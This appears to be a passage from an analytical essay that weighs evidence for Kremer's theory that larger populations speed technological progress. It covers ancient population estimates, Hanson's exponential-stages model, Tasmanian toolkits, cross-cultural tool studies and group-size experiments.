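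He answered that McEvedy and Jones seemed to have a different theory from his. He read them as thinking that population rose after major inventions such as farming and then levelled off. If they had filled gaps by assuming steady exponential growth, that assumption would favour the hypothesis he was trying to reject.

This is right if growth accelerated and the compilers smoothed the acceleration away, but wrong if growth stalled. McEvedy and Jones defended their figure for AD 1 partly by arguing that having about 100 million fewer people then than in 1000 fitted an "exponentially rising curve" better. Suppose the population was actually 265 million at both dates. Growth would then have been zero, but their figures imply 0.044% a year. An assumption of steady growth would have hidden a thousand-year exception to Kremer's theory.

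Kremer also notes that growth in the deep past was so slow that even a large percentage error in the growth rate is tiny in absolute terms. He thinks the absolute error for 300,000 to 25,000 BC is probably smaller than for 1600 to 1650. Such small errors have little effect on the slope of his line, but this doesn't help to show that growth rose with population in antiquity.

As one check, Roodman gave his oldest figures a third of the weight of modern ones. He also scaled the whole series down and then up, which had little effect on his estimates, but this changes growth rates less than it might seem to. The scaling multiplies or divides output by 2.7 in 10,000 BC, 2.1 in AD 1 and 1.3 in 1700. Growth stays between 0.036% and 0.041% a year before AD 1, and between 0.07% and 0.12% from then until 1700. Roodman therefore never tests a history in which growth doesn't speed up after AD 1.

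### Which claims survive

A harsher test is to choose the combination of errors that makes growth in each period as slow or as fast as possible. From 10,000 BC onward, the table below uses the ends of HYDE's ranges. For the period before farming, it varies Deevey's first figure by a factor of ten either way and the population in 10,000 BC from 1 to 20 million.

| Period | Slowest growth per year | Fastest growth per year |
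|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 to 10,000 BC | About 0 | 0.0007% |
| 10,000 BC to AD 1 | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| AD 1 to 1700 | 0.005% | 0.15% |
| 1800 to 1900 | 0.36% | 0.77% |

Average growth was far slower before farming than after it, and far slower in early farming societies than in the nineteenth century. No combination of errors within these ranges reverses either comparison. But these are averages over very long periods, so they can't rule out bursts of fast growth followed by collapses.

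The shape of the curve before 1500 is much less certain. The ranges for the periods before and after AD 1 overlap almost completely, so the data can't show whether growth sped up, slowed down or stayed the same during most of the farming era.

The ancient figures also can't determine the exponent, B. We can roughly estimate it by comparing population and growth in just two periods, 10,000 to 5000 BC and 1800 to 1900. Kremer's figures give 0.90 and HYDE's give 0.55, mainly because their population estimates for 5000 BC differ.

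## One accelerating curve or several steady stages

The ancient population figures can't show whether growth sped up during the farming era, so growth may instead have been steady within each of the foraging, farming and industrial eras. On this view, the growth rate still rose enormously over the whole record, but it did so in two or three jumps, and between jumps a large population grew no faster than a small one.

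### Hanson's sequence of stages

Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, gave this description a mathematical form. He treated world output as a sum of parts, each growing exponentially at its own fixed rate:

Y(t) = c₁·2^(t/T₁) + c₂·2^(t/T₂) + …

Each part has a doubling time T and a size c at a chosen starting date. A fast-growing part is negligible at first, then overtakes the others and sets the growth rate of the total. That rate is nearly constant except around the times when one part overtakes the others.

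Hanson fitted the sum to 54 estimates of world output over two million years. The estimates come from De Long's series, with newer population figures for the time before farming. The best fit has four parts.

| Stage | Doubling time | Growth per year | Became the largest part | Increase in output due to the stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 230,000 years | 0.0003% | 2,000,000 BC | About 400-fold |
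| Farming | 860 years | 0.08% | 4700 BC | About 180-fold |
| Unnamed | 58 years | 1.2% | 1730 | About 9-fold |
| Industry | 15 years | 4.7% | 1903 | About 80-fold so far |

Hanson couldn't find a natural interpretation for the third part, which seems only to make the change from farming to industry gradual enough. In a second version, he dropped it and let the equation determine how abruptly one stage replaces another. Farming then replaces foraging abruptly, and industry replaces farming slowly. He found this plausible because farmers and hunters competed for the same land, while industry and farming helped each other.

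By Hanson's measure, the four-part sum has an average error of 1.8%, compared with 10% for the best hyperbola, which reaches infinity in 2004. But the sum should fit better, because it has eight adjustable numbers and a hyperbola has two or three. A forecast is a fairer test. When fitted only to data up to 1900, the four-part sum predicted that output would grow 35-fold by 2000, and in Hanson's series it grew 37-fold. The second version predicted only 22-fold growth. Hanson reports no such test for the hyperbola.

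His industrial stage also grows faster than in most series because it includes De Long's fourfold allowance for new goods, which adds about 0.7 percentage points a year if spread evenly over two centuries. Even without the allowance, the stage would grow at about 4% a year, somewhat above the roughly 3.5% in Roodman's series since 1970, though the hyperbola's error for recent growth is larger.

Roodman objects that the sum, taken literally, implies that the seeds of every later stage existed two million years ago. The objection is sound, because if industry produced roughly a trillion dollars a year in 1903 and had always doubled every 15 years, its output before about 1435 would have been too small to feed one person. The equation describes how one stage overtakes another, but it doesn't explain how a stage begins.

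Hanson suggests that a stage may be possible only once the economy reaches a certain size, or that a larger economy may have more chances of discovering it. If a further stage resembled the earlier ones, its doubling time would be between 18 days and four years in his first version, and about two weeks in his second. He extrapolates these figures from three or four past jumps, one of them from the growth of animal brains to the growth of human populations.

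### The record without the industrial era

A single jump in growth, such as from zero before 1700 to a steady 2% a year afterwards, can produce a regression estimate of B well above zero. In *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, this is Garfinkel's main objection to Kremer's statistics, and it led him to repeat the analysis without data from the industrial era.

For population from 10,000 BC to 1700, his confidence interval for B runs from about −0.2 to 0.5, which includes exponential growth (B = 0) and excludes Kremer's value of 1. When he extended the data a little at a time, B did not become significantly positive until about 1750. Giving longer periods more weight made it positive for most end dates, but only because of the period from 10,000 to 5000 BC, when growth was very slow. Slow growth while farming was still spreading is consistent with both a single accelerating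 curve and several steady stages.

The AI researcher Paul Christiano, replying to Garfinkel, argued that a series of exponentials deserves less initial credence because it has more adjustable parts. He added that it fits badly after 1500, where the data are best, since the growth rate kept rising for centuries instead of jumping to a new level. Garfinkel answered that a transition lasting several centuries need not look like a sum of exponentials. He also noted that potatoes and maize reached the Old World from the Americas at this time, and he regards the resulting surge in population as partly a one-off. Both answers are reasonable, but a stages theory that allows transitions of any shape is hard to refute.

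Christiano also projected farming-era growth backwards. If population grew fivefold between AD 1 and 1700, the same growth rate from 10,000 BC would have increased it about 13,000-fold by AD 1. In Kremer's figures, it increased about 42-fold, so the growth rate was not constant after 10,000 BC.

The objection is much weaker if the farming stage began later, as in Hanson's model, where it takes over around 4700 BC. In both Kremer's and HYDE's figures, the average population growth rate was almost the same in the five thousand years before AD 1 as in the 1,700 years after it. But the rate more than doubled after AD 1000 in both series, so the averages hide either an acceleration or a long setback followed by a recovery.

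Garfinkel also looked at archaeological evidence that doesn't depend on the usual compilations. Researchers count the human remains, pieces of charcoal and similar deposits from each period and use the counts as a guide to population. In many regions the counts rise steeply within a short time and then level off or fall, which suggests that population jumped and then stagnated. The researchers often attribute the rise to the start of intensive farming.

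Christiano was not persuaded, because the supposed turning point differs from region to region and he found that random histories generated by a continuously accelerating model often look like two curves joined together. He also doubted that deposits track population when people are changing how they live. Garfinkel thought there was about a one-in-three chance that these data are useless for settling the question.

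Part of the disagreement is about which centuries matter most. If growth tends to speed up after a certain number of doublings, recent history provides much of the evidence, because population doubled about three times between 1700 and 1990, compared with seven times in the 11,700 years before. If growth is equally likely to speed up in any century, the long farming era should provide most of the evidence.

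Garfinkel prefers stages more because of what historians know about the Industrial Revolution than because of the numbers. The Industrial Revolution began in Britain, while China, with perhaps thirty times as many people, made little technical progress. Before fossil fuels, almost all energy came from plants that people ate, fed to animals or burned, which set a soft limit on output per person. Christiano replied that a lead of a few centuries is small compared with the random variation that a model like Roodman's allows. He thought China might well have industrialized within another 500 or 1,000 years.

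### Where the hyperbola begins

Yakovenko combines both kinds of growth in his fit to the years before 1700. The growth rate has a steady part, which alone would multiply the population by about 2.7 every 2,800 years, and a part that rises with population. (The abstract gives 2,080 years, but the paper's calculations use 2,800.) The two parts are equal at 390 million people, which his curve reaches in 1191, so the steady part contributed more to growth for most of the farming era.

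If population had stayed on this curve after the break that he dates to about 1693, the world would now have about 0.8 billion people instead of 8 billion.

Nielsen (2015), in *Hyperbolic Growth of the World Population in the Past 12,000 Years*, instead finds three hyperbolic stretches, from 10,000 to 500 BC, from AD 500 to 1200 and from 1400 to 1950. Together they cover 89% of those 12,000 years. He concludes that the Industrial Revolution had no effect on population growth, because the same hyperbola describes the centuries before and after it.

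The two accounts can be compared for the three centuries before Yakovenko's break, using each writer's fitted equation. Populations are in millions.

| Year | Kremer's figures | Nielsen's hyperbola | Yakovenko's earlier curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1400 | 350 | 350 | 456 |
| 1500 | 425 | 416 | 494 |
| 1600 | 545 | 511 | 536 |
| 1700 | 610 | 662 | 585 |

The two curves differ most in 1400, a low point soon after the Black Death. Nielsen's curve starts from this low point, so growth is already fast in the fifteenth century. Yakovenko's passes well above it, so fast growth seems to begin only around 1700. If much of the growth after 1400 was recovery from the plague, Nielsen's hyperbola starts too early.

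Nielsen's earliest stretch is a bigger problem for the theory that more people make progress faster. The fitted curve rises so steeply that it would have reached infinity in 104 BC, according to *Explaining the Origin of the Anthropocene and Predicting Its Future* (2017). Instead, the fitted growth rate fell from 0.252% a year in 500 BC to 0.066% in AD 500, while population rose from 114 to 192 million. Relative to population, the growth rate fell to less than a sixth of its earlier level. The 89% is also less impressive than it sounds, because Nielsen fitted a separate curve to each stretch and left out the centuries between them.

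### When productivity began to grow in England

Population is only an indirect guide to technology. For England, economists can estimate productivity from wages and population, both of which are unusually well documented. Bouscasse, Nakamura and Steinsson (2025), in *When Did Growth Begin?*, start from a relationship that holds if land is fixed:

ln(wage) = constant + ln(productivity) − α·ln(population)

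With productivity unchanged, a larger population lowers wages, and α measures by how much. The Black Death helps estimate α because it cut the population sharply for reasons unrelated to the economy. Once α is known, any rise in wages beyond what the change in population would cause counts as a rise in productivity.

England's population halved between 1300 and 1450, and real wages rose substantially. The population then recovered and wages fell, and by 1630 both were almost exactly back at their 1300 levels. If productivity had grown much between 1300 and 1630, wages would have been higher in 1630 than in 1300. During the seventeenth century, wages and population began to rise together.

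In Kremer's simple model, if land's share of output is one third, productivity grows at a third of the rate of population. Applying this to his population figures gives a rough estimate of world productivity growth for comparison.

| Period | England, growth per decade | World, implied by population |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1600 | 0% | 0.2% |
| 1600 to 1800 | 2% | 0.8% |
| Nineteenth century | 5% | 2% |

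The English estimates are for 1250 to 1590, 1600 to 1800 and 1810 to 1860, and the first figure for the world is for 1200 to 1500. Bouscasse and colleagues note that the slow medieval growth in Kremer's data is within their margin of error, so the English evidence doesn't rule out that growth. It does indicate a distinct change around 1600, before steam power and factories. In a 2023 draft, they put the rates for the two later periods at 3% and 6%, but the starting date was the same.

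Other methods give different results. In a series by the economic historian Gregory Clark, English productivity was no higher in the mid-nineteenth century than in the fifteenth, but Bouscasse and colleagues find that it rose by 95% between 1500 and 1850. They assume that employers paid workers what an extra worker added to output, and they rely mainly on the wages of unskilled builders.

They attribute much of the faster output growth during the Industrial Revolution to land becoming less important, as coal replaced energy sources that people had previously grown. This complicates the use of population to measure ideas, because population growth can accelerate even if ideas arrive no faster. In Kremer's model, if technology improves by 0.2% a year, a fall in the land share from a third to a tenth raises population growth from 0.6% to 2%.

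They also find that population responded slowly to income. Before the Industrial Revolution, half of the loss from a plague still remained after more than a century. Population would have adjusted just as slowly to a sudden improvement in technology, so the improvement could appear in the population record as a gradual acceleration.

### Theories with two regimes

Economists have built models that produce a takeoff without a continuous hyperbola. Hansen and Prescott (2002), in *Malthus to Solow*, show how this could happen without any change in the economy's structure. Their economy can produce the same goods in two ways, one that needs land and one that doesn't. At first only the method that needs land is profitable, and population growth cancels any gain in income. Meanwhile, the other method improves until it becomes worth using. Land then matters less, and income per person starts to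 rise.

A simple example shows why the change can seem sudden. Suppose a worker without land can produce a tenth of what a farm worker earns, and this amount grows by 0.5% a year while farm wages stay the same. Nobody switches to producing without land for about 460 years, because until then farm work earns more. A historian looking at output would see a long period of little change followed by a takeoff, although the improvement was steady throughout.

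Population has no effect on invention in this model, because both methods improve at rates set outside the model. The model therefore accounts for the Industrial Revolution without the theory that more people produce more ideas. But it assumes that a method improves for centuries while nobody uses it, and it doesn't explain where the improvements come from.

In Oded Galor and David Weil's model, published in 2000, more people produce faster technical progress. Progress is slow at first, so education brings little benefit. As population grows, technology changes faster, until parents benefit from having fewer children and educating them better. Educated people then speed up progress further. The economy passes through distinct stages, but population growth moves it out of the first.

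A takeoff therefore doesn't show whether people produce ideas. Evidence that growth came in stages would count against Kremer's continuous curve but would not show which of these two models is right.

### What would separate the two readings

The two readings predict very different ratios between the growth rates after and before AD 1 in the farming era. These predictions use Kremer's population figures for 5000 BC, AD 1 and 1700. The table ignores random shocks.

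| Theory or data | Growth after AD 1 divided by growth before |
|---|---|
| Steady growth, B = 0 | 1 |
| B = 0.56, Roodman's estimate for population | About 4 |
| B = 1, Kremer's simple model | About 17 |
| Kremer's figures | 1.1 |
| HYDE's central figures | 1.1 |
| Ends of HYDE's ranges | 0.05 to 16 |

Taken at face value, the central estimates strongly favour steady growth, but they deserve only modest weight because HYDE's margins of error are wide and the compilers often assumed steady growth. Even in perfect data, plagues and wars could also have hidden an underlying acceleration.

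A convincing test would need independent population counts for several large regions, at dates a few centuries apart and with errors well below a factor of two. More estimates of world population from the same sources would not help. A single accelerating process would become much more likely if growth rates in most of these regions rose along with population between 3000 BC and 1500, and a series of steady stages would become much more likely if the rates stayed level while population multiplied.

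After the takeoff, growth should settle at a new constant rate if the industrial era is a stage, and keep rising if the curve is hyperbolic. World output has grown at a fairly steady rate since 1970, which favours stages. However, growth could also be steady because falling birth rates broke the link between output and population. Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth* still judges the past data a reasonable though ambiguous fit with acceleration.

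### What steady stages would mean for ideas

If growth was constant through the farming era, people may still have produced ideas. In Kremer's general model, the scale effect is zero when the increasing difficulty of finding ideas exactly offsets the advantage of having more inventors. With ψ = 1 and a land share of a third, this happens at φ = −2, close to the value of −2.1 that Roodman took from American research data. Ten times as many farmers would then produce ten times as many ideas, but each idea would improve technology by a tenth as much in percentage terms. Growth would be steady, and the population record would not be evidence that the number of people mattered, because a model in which technology improved regardless of population would produce the same curve.

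Total output could also grow steadily despite faster invention in a small part of the economy. In the discussion of Garfinkel's essay, the economic historian Anton Howes pointed out that even a huge advance in manufacturing in 1300 would hardly have changed total output, because most people farmed. The same advance would have had a much larger effect once manufacturing employed a large share of workers.

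Population size might also have mattered mainly for the timing of the jumps between stages, as in Hanson's suggestion that a larger economy has more chances of discovering a new stage. Population would then still have a role, but there would be much less evidence for it. Kremer's regressions use 37 periods, but if only the jumps count, world history has two main cases, the beginnings of farming and of industry. Population was only one of many things that differed between them.

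Garfinkel thinks those other differences matter a lot. He imagines the foragers of 10,000 BC with today's population and nothing else changed. If ideas get harder to find as technology advances, the theory implies that these foragers would soon progress faster than we do, since they would have as many potential inventors and easier discoveries to make. He concedes that this stretches the theory unfairly. But foragers who move constantly can't accumulate much equipment, and they have no writing to record what they learn. If such things determine how much each person can contribute, research productivity changed from one stage to the next, but Kremer's simple model treats it as constant.

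## Whether population is the cause, and what isolated societies show

Even if growth did accelerate along a single curve, the number of people need not have been the cause. Many pairs of ψ, the effect of people, and φ, the effect of existing technology, give the same scale effect:

B = ψ − ℓ(1−φ)

At a land share of one third, each of these versions gives B = 1.

| Version | ψ | φ |
|---|---|---|
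| Kremer's simple model | 1 | 1 |
| Kremer's estimate | 6/5 | 2/5 |
| Knowledge alone | 0 | 4 |

In the last version, technology grows at the rate g·A³, regardless of population. Under the Malthusian limit, population is also proportional to A³, so its growth rate still rises in proportion to its size. A perfect census of every century would show the same population curve in all three cases.

### Could knowledge have grown by itself?

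Kremer rejects the last version because it doesn't fit what happened after the Second World War. Technology doubled, so under that version its growth rate should have risen eightfold. If technology had been growing at 2% a year in 1945, it would have been growing at 16% by about 1960 and would have reached infinity two years later.

He extends the argument to every φ above 1. In such a model, the growth rate rises ever faster, even with a constant population. By his figures, growth in income per person rose from 0.5% to 2% a year over the nineteenth century, but did not rise by as much again in the twentieth. These figures conflict with the model even more than he suggests. If technology alone had produced the nineteenth-century rise, φ would have been 2.5, and growth would have become infinite by about 1933.

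But this argument works only if growth really did accelerate before modern times. For a given B, the version without people needs

φ = 1 + B/ℓ

With Roodman's B of 0.55, φ is 2.65 and doubling technology should triple its growth rate, which didn't happen either. With B = 0, φ is 1 and technology grows at a constant rate, as it roughly did after the war. So if growth was steady throughout the farming era, twentieth-century growth doesn't rule out a version of the model without people.

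Kremer recognises another possibility, that φ was about four until recently and is now below one. He considers this less plausible and less simple than a theory in which research requires people. His point about simplicity is a good one. His own theory also needs something to change in modern times, but demographers have observed that change directly, as birth rates fell while incomes rose. Nobody has independent evidence that φ was ever close to four.

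His other reply is weaker. He doubts that one innovation now makes another less likely than before, because systematic science has replaced tinkering. But science can make researchers more productive even as each further improvement gets harder, and the American research data that Roodman used imply a φ of about −2 today. Kremer also lets φ vary when it helps his argument, suggesting that it may have been unusually high around 1800 and when people in the Americas began farming.

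### Output, inventiveness and climate

The number of people may also stand in for something else that rose with it. One candidate is total output. If people spend a constant share of their income on research, as the economists Robert Barro and Xavier Sala-i-Martin proposed, then

dA/dt = k·Y = k·A·P^(2/3)

where k is a constant and the land share is a third. This is the research equation with φ = 1 and ψ = 2/3, so B is 2/3. As long as the Malthusian limit keeps income per person constant, output rises in proportion to population, and the historical record can hardly show which of the two pays for ideas. They separate once people get richer, because output can then grow without more people. This simple version fits the modern period badly, though. Population doubled between 1950 and 1990, so technology should have been growing about 65% faster at the end, even before counting any rise in income.

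People may also have become more inventive. Collins (2013) notes in *Population, technological progress and the evolution of innovative potential* that average brain volume rose from about 900 to 1,350 cubic centimetres over the million years that Kremer's data cover. In his model, a larger population has more mutations as well as more inventors, and some mutations make people better at inventing. Population size still matters, but part of the early acceleration comes from better inventors. By the time population growth accelerates sharply, further evolution contributes almost nothing. Collins doesn't identify or measure the trait, so his model shows only that research productivity need not have been constant.

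For the time before farming, climate is a strong rival to population as an explanation for technological progress. *Stagnation and Innovation Before Agriculture* (Dow and Reed, 2008) reviews archaeological studies of western Europe, Peru, Australia and other regions. Population density often stayed level for thousands of years or moved with the climate, and technology had at most a faint effect on it. World population could still rise because people took the same techniques to new continents. Dow and Reed argue that two bursts of progress began with better climates. Population grew, so people began gathering foods they had previously ignored, and then got better at it. The role of population in this account is closer to Boserup's idea of need than to a growing supply of inventors.

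### The regions that rising seas cut off

World data can't distinguish between these explanations, so Kremer compares the regions that lost contact with each other when the seas rose around 10,000 BC: the Old World, the Americas, mainland Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island, a small island near Tasmania. If each began with the same technology and population density, the larger regions had more people. Technology should then have progressed faster in the larger regions if population matters, and progress should otherwise be unrelated to land area.

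When Columbus re-established contact, the Old World had the most advanced technology. The Americas came next, with farming, cities and the elaborate calendars of the Aztecs and Maya. Mainland Australians were hunters and gatherers. Tasmanians lacked several mainland tools, including boomerangs, spear-throwers and stone tools with handles. The last inhabitants of Flinders Island, which has only about 680 square kilometres of land, had died out some 4,000 years after the sea isolated them.

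So technology ranked in the same order as land area. Four regions can be ranked in 24 ways, so Kremer puts the probability of this ranking at 1 in 24 if population had no effect. Adding Flinders Island as a fifth region lowers it to 1 in 120.

Comparing isolated societies by land area has an important advantage over the time series. Better technology increases population, but it didn't enlarge the continents, so technology can't have caused the differences in land area.

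Kremer also uses his simple model to predict how dense each population should have become. If d₀ is the density in 10,000 BC, T the land area, t the years since then and s the constant in the hyperbolic equation, density should be

d = 1 / (1/d₀ − s·T·t)

He sets d₀ at 0.031 people per square kilometre everywhere and chooses s so that the Old World comes out right.

| Region | Land (million km²) | Population in 1500 (millions) | Actual density (per km²) | Predicted density (per km²) |
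|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84 | 407 | 4.85 | 4.85 (by construction) |
| Americas | 38 | 14 | 0.36 | 0.056 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 | 0.034 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.0012 to 0.005 | 0.018 to 0.074 | 0.031 |

The model correctly predicts that density would hardly rise in Australia or Tasmania, but it badly underestimates the population of the Americas, at about 2.2 million instead of 14 million. Even 14 million is at the low end of published estimates. Kremer suggests starting with a world population of 10 million instead of 4 million, and treating sub-Saharan Africa as a separate region because so little technology crossed the Sahara. These changes raise the predicted density of the Americas to about 0.2 people per square kilometer, still well below the 0.36 implied by a population of 14 million.

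Another problem is that the value of s implies growth of 3.35% a year per billion people, more than six times the slope Kremer finds in the world record. He attributes part of the gap to treating the regions separately rather than treating the world as a unit. The prediction for the Old World is also extremely sensitive to s, because the model is close to its singularity by 1500. If s were 1% higher, the model would predict an infinite Old World population before 1492.

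The economist David Romer pointed out to Kremer that a φ above 1 and a ψ below 1 could match the American figure. This part of the evidence fits better if existing knowledge matters more and population size matters less. Kremer replies that such values contradict the modern data, which is true if φ has stayed the same.

### What else differed between the regions

The odds of 1 in 24 assume that nothing else that helps technology is correlated with land area. But a larger continent is likely to have more kinds of plants and animals. Jared Diamond, whose 1993 article on Tasmania Kremer cites, later argued in *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997) that Eurasia's lead came largely from its many species suitable for farming. He also argued that because Eurasia stretches from east to west, crops could spread a long way through similar climates, whereas in the Americas they had to spread north and south.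 Ashraf and Galor's finding that regions with more species suitable for farming began farming earlier supports the first part of his argument.

Such differences would not have to be large. Suppose population had no effect on invention and knowledge alone produced the acceleration. Density in each region would then follow a hyperbola that doesn't depend on land area. The Americas would have reached their actual density of 0.36 in 1500 if their growth constant had, for whatever reason, been only 8% lower than the Old World's. Self-reinforcing growth turns small differences into very large ones, so the size of the gap between the regions is not evidence that population caused it. The only evidence here is the order in which the regions rank, and there are just four or five regions.

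The densities also reflect climate and land quality. More than half of Australia is desert, while most of Tasmania has fairly good rainfall. Dow and Reed cite a study of 167 indigenous societies in which rainfall, frost, slope and the variety of habitats predicted how densely hunter-gatherers lived. Density is therefore a poor measure of technology for Australia and Tasmania.

Flinders Island adds less evidence than the odds suggest, because a few people on a small island can die out from drought, disease or bad luck rather than from inventing too little. Kremer also mentions Britain, which the sea cut off around 5500 BC and where immigrants introduced farming and metalworking. But most of continental Europe also got farming from elsewhere.

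### Tasmania

The comparison between Tasmania and mainland Australia avoids some of these problems, because neither population farmed and they had shared a culture before the sea divided them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, argues that Tasmanians fell behind the mainland and also lost skills they once had. At European contact, their toolkit had about 24 items. Mainlanders across the strait had nearly all of these plus hundreds of others, including nets, barbed spears and sewn bark canoes.

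Bone tools provide the clearest evidence of loss. Seven thousand years ago, one Tasmanian site had three stone tools for every bone tool. By 4,000 years ago it had fifteen, and by about 3,500 years ago bone tools had disappeared. Fish bones had also disappeared from Tasmanian sites by 3,800 years ago, although fish had once been a major food. Some archaeologists doubt that Tasmanians ever fished, because the bones may have come from the stomachs of seals. Henrich replies that seal bones still appear at sites after fish bones stop, and that his argument doesn't depend on fishing.

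His explanation concerns how people learn. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the previous generation. Most do somewhat worse than that person, but a few do better through luck or experiment, and the next generation copies the best of them. A larger group is more likely to include someone who does better. If a is the typical shortfall in copying, b measures how much the results vary and N is the number of learners, average skill changes in each generation by

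−a + b·(0.577 + ln N)

Skill improves only if N is above a threshold:

N* = e^(a/b − 0.577)

A skill with a/b = 8, for example, needs about 1,670 learners. Henrich estimates that about 800 of Tasmania's 4,000 people might learn a given craft, since men and women did different work and he leaves out children and older people. A group of 800 would gradually lose this skill but keep one with a/b = 7, which needs only about 620. So a small population can go on improving simple tools while it loses complex ones.

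Henrich tests whether the cold maritime climate explains Tasmania's simple tools by comparing Tasmania with Tierra del Fuego, which is further south. People there also hunted seals and gathered shellfish, but they had bows, several kinds of barbed spear, nets and fitted clothing. Making a bone-tipped arrow took them 14 steps and seven tools. The comparison is good evidence that climate is not the whole explanation. It is weaker evidence that population size matters, because Tierra del Fuego had only about twice as many people as Tasmania, and doubling the population has a small effect in Henrich's equation. Its inhabitants were also in contact with larger populations to the north, which probably mattered more.

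Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, dispute both the Tasmanian history and Henrich's model. They accept only the loss of bone points as certain. People made these by breaking long bones and rubbing the ends on a rough surface. Tasmanians still made baskets, waterproof shelters and seaworthy bark canoes after they stopped making bone points, though all of these are harder to make. If a small population had made difficult skills impossible to keep, bone points should not have been lost first. *Population Size Does Not Predict Artifact Complexity* also concludes that the Tasmanian evidence doesn't support Henrich's model.

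Vaesen and colleagues add that people in small societies learn mainly from their parents. In their simulations, population size has no effect if people copy only a parent of the same sex, or copy what most others do. Henrich had considered a mixture, in which people sometimes copy a parent and sometimes the most skilled person. This slows the process but doesn't change the threshold. The estimates he cites for the importance of learning from parents range from about 5% to 80%, so his mechanism is possible, but nobody has shown that Tasmanians learned this way. They could also have made up for a shortage of gifted craftsmen by practising more.

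The criticism strongly challenges the claim that Tasmanians lost complex skills because their population was small. It is a weaker challenge to Kremer's theory, which requires only that a small population progress more slowly than a large one. Tasmania's toolkit was much smaller than the mainland's whether its people lost the missing tools or never invented them.

### Toolkits in many societies

To get beyond a handful of isolated regions, anthropologists have compared the tools of dozens of small societies. *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania* (2010), by Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd, compares the tools that ten Pacific island groups used for fishing and gathering shellfish at early European contact. Kline and Boyd counted the kinds of tool and the parts in each. A stick for prying clams off a reef has one part, for example, and a baited bamboo crab trap has 16,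 according to the science writer Matt Ridley. Island groups with more people had more kinds of tool and more complex ones.

Studies elsewhere have had mixed results. *An experimental demonstration of the effect of group size on cultural accumulation* (Kempe and Mesoudi, 2014) lists Kline and Boyd's study alongside three by the anthropologist Mark Collard and his colleagues.

| Study | Societies | Larger populations had more complex tools? |
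|---|---|---|
| Collard, 2005 | 20 hunter-gatherer, mostly North American | No |
| Kline and Boyd, 2010 | 10 Pacific island groups | Yes |
| Collard, 2011 | 45 food-producing | Yes |
| Collard, 2011 | 34 hunter-gatherer | No |
| Collard, 2013 | 40 food-producing | Yes |

*Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* reports that population accounted for 27% of the variation in the number of tool types and 39% in the total number of parts. The risk of food running short had no significant effect once the analysis included population. Among hunter-gatherers the pattern is reversed. *Tool use as adaptation* describes evidence from North America that foragers in riskier environments had more elaborate tools.

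Vaesen, Collard and colleagues counted eight studies that tested population against at least one other explanation, and only two found an effect of population. They object that even these two didn't account for specialisation, since larger societies can support full-time smiths and carpenters. This objection matters for whether Henrich's copying mechanism is correct, but it doesn't count against Kremer, because specialisation is one of the ways Kuznets expected more people to produce more knowledge.

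Results for farmers and foragers may differ partly because of how population is measured. An island has a clear boundary, but a band of foragers on a continent may learn from many neighbours who are left out of a count of its members. *Modelling effects of inter-group contact* notes that contact lets groups combine their techniques. *Effective population size for culturally evolving traits* shows that a large population can behave like a much smaller one when many people learn from one person. These are plausible reasons why the forager studies might miss a real effect, but they also make the theory harder to refute.

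The positive results have a more serious weakness, because the tools in these studies are for getting food, and better tools feed more people. The Malthusian half of Kremer's theory therefore implies that societies with better toolkits should be larger, even if population has no effect on invention. He would expect a correlation among farmers or islanders either way, so finding one doesn't show that ψ is above zero. Comparing toolkits with land area, as he did for the isolated regions, would be a better test.

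### Group size in the laboratory

Experiments avoid this problem because the researcher chooses the size of each group. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had 366 male students design tools in a computer game, in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Each student saw a demonstration of a simple arrowhead and a complex fishing net, then played 15 rounds and could see his group's designs and scores after each one. According to Science News Explores' *Bigger groups make better tools*, the groups of 8 and 16 performed about equally well and better than the smaller groups. They improved the arrowhead and maintained the net's quality, while the smaller groups did neither.

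Andersson and Read (2014), in *Group size and cultural complexity*, reanalysed the data to test whether larger groups kept the net more often than expected from their number of members, and concluded that larger groups did worse. Derex (2014), in *Derex et al. reply*, answered that the number of members is the main reason group size should matter. He estimated that a lone player had an 80% chance of making only arrowheads by the end. If players were independent, the chance that at least one member still made nets would be 36% in a group of two, 59% in a group of four, 83% in a group of eight and 97% in a group of sixteen.

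Derex's argument is stronger as far as Kremer's theory is concerned, because the theory implies that larger groups do better even if no one in them becomes more capable. Derex found that individuals in larger groups were somewhat more likely to make nets, but the difference was not statistically significant.

Kempe and Mesoudi divided 80 students into ten chains of four generations and gave each student 12 minutes to work on the same 100-piece jigsaw puzzle from scratch. Students could see one unfinished puzzle from the previous generation in half the chains and three in the other half. The number of pieces they connected rose over the generations only in the chains where they could see three, apparently because they combined what they learned from each.

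An experiment with paper planes gave the opposite result. Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019), in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, tested 543 students in chains of eight generations. When students saw one plane from the previous generation, flight distance rose by 1.21 metres over the eight generations. When they saw two, it rose by only 0.22 metres, and when they saw four, it fell by 0.23 metres. Students working alone gained 1.38 metres, though they each built eight planes instead of one.

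The larger groups did start with better planes to copy, as the theory implies. But students had to study every plane, good or bad, and those who saw more planes copied them less accurately. Fay and colleagues suggest that these students had too much to remember. In Derex's experiment, players could look at the scores and choose one design. Pieces of a puzzle are also easier to combine than features of two different planes. The benefit of a larger group therefore depends on whether people can find the best ideas and put them together.

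More recent reviews reach different conclusions depending on the evidence they cover. *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, a review of laboratory work, reports that culture is more likely to accumulate in larger or partly connected groups. *Expanding the causal menu*, a review of research on human evolution, cites surveys of hunter-gatherers in which environmental risk predicts toolkits better than population density does. The experiments show that larger groups can help culture accumulate under suitable conditions. But they cover only about an hour and at most 16 people, and the student participants could already see a workable design or were reassembling a picture that someone else had made.

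### From a ranking to an exponent

The isolated regions differed in population size for reasons unrelated to technology, so comparing them provides evidence that a curve of world population cannot. The comparison makes it less likely that ψ is zero, but it doesn't show that ψ is close to one, because any positive effect of population would tend to produce the same ranking.

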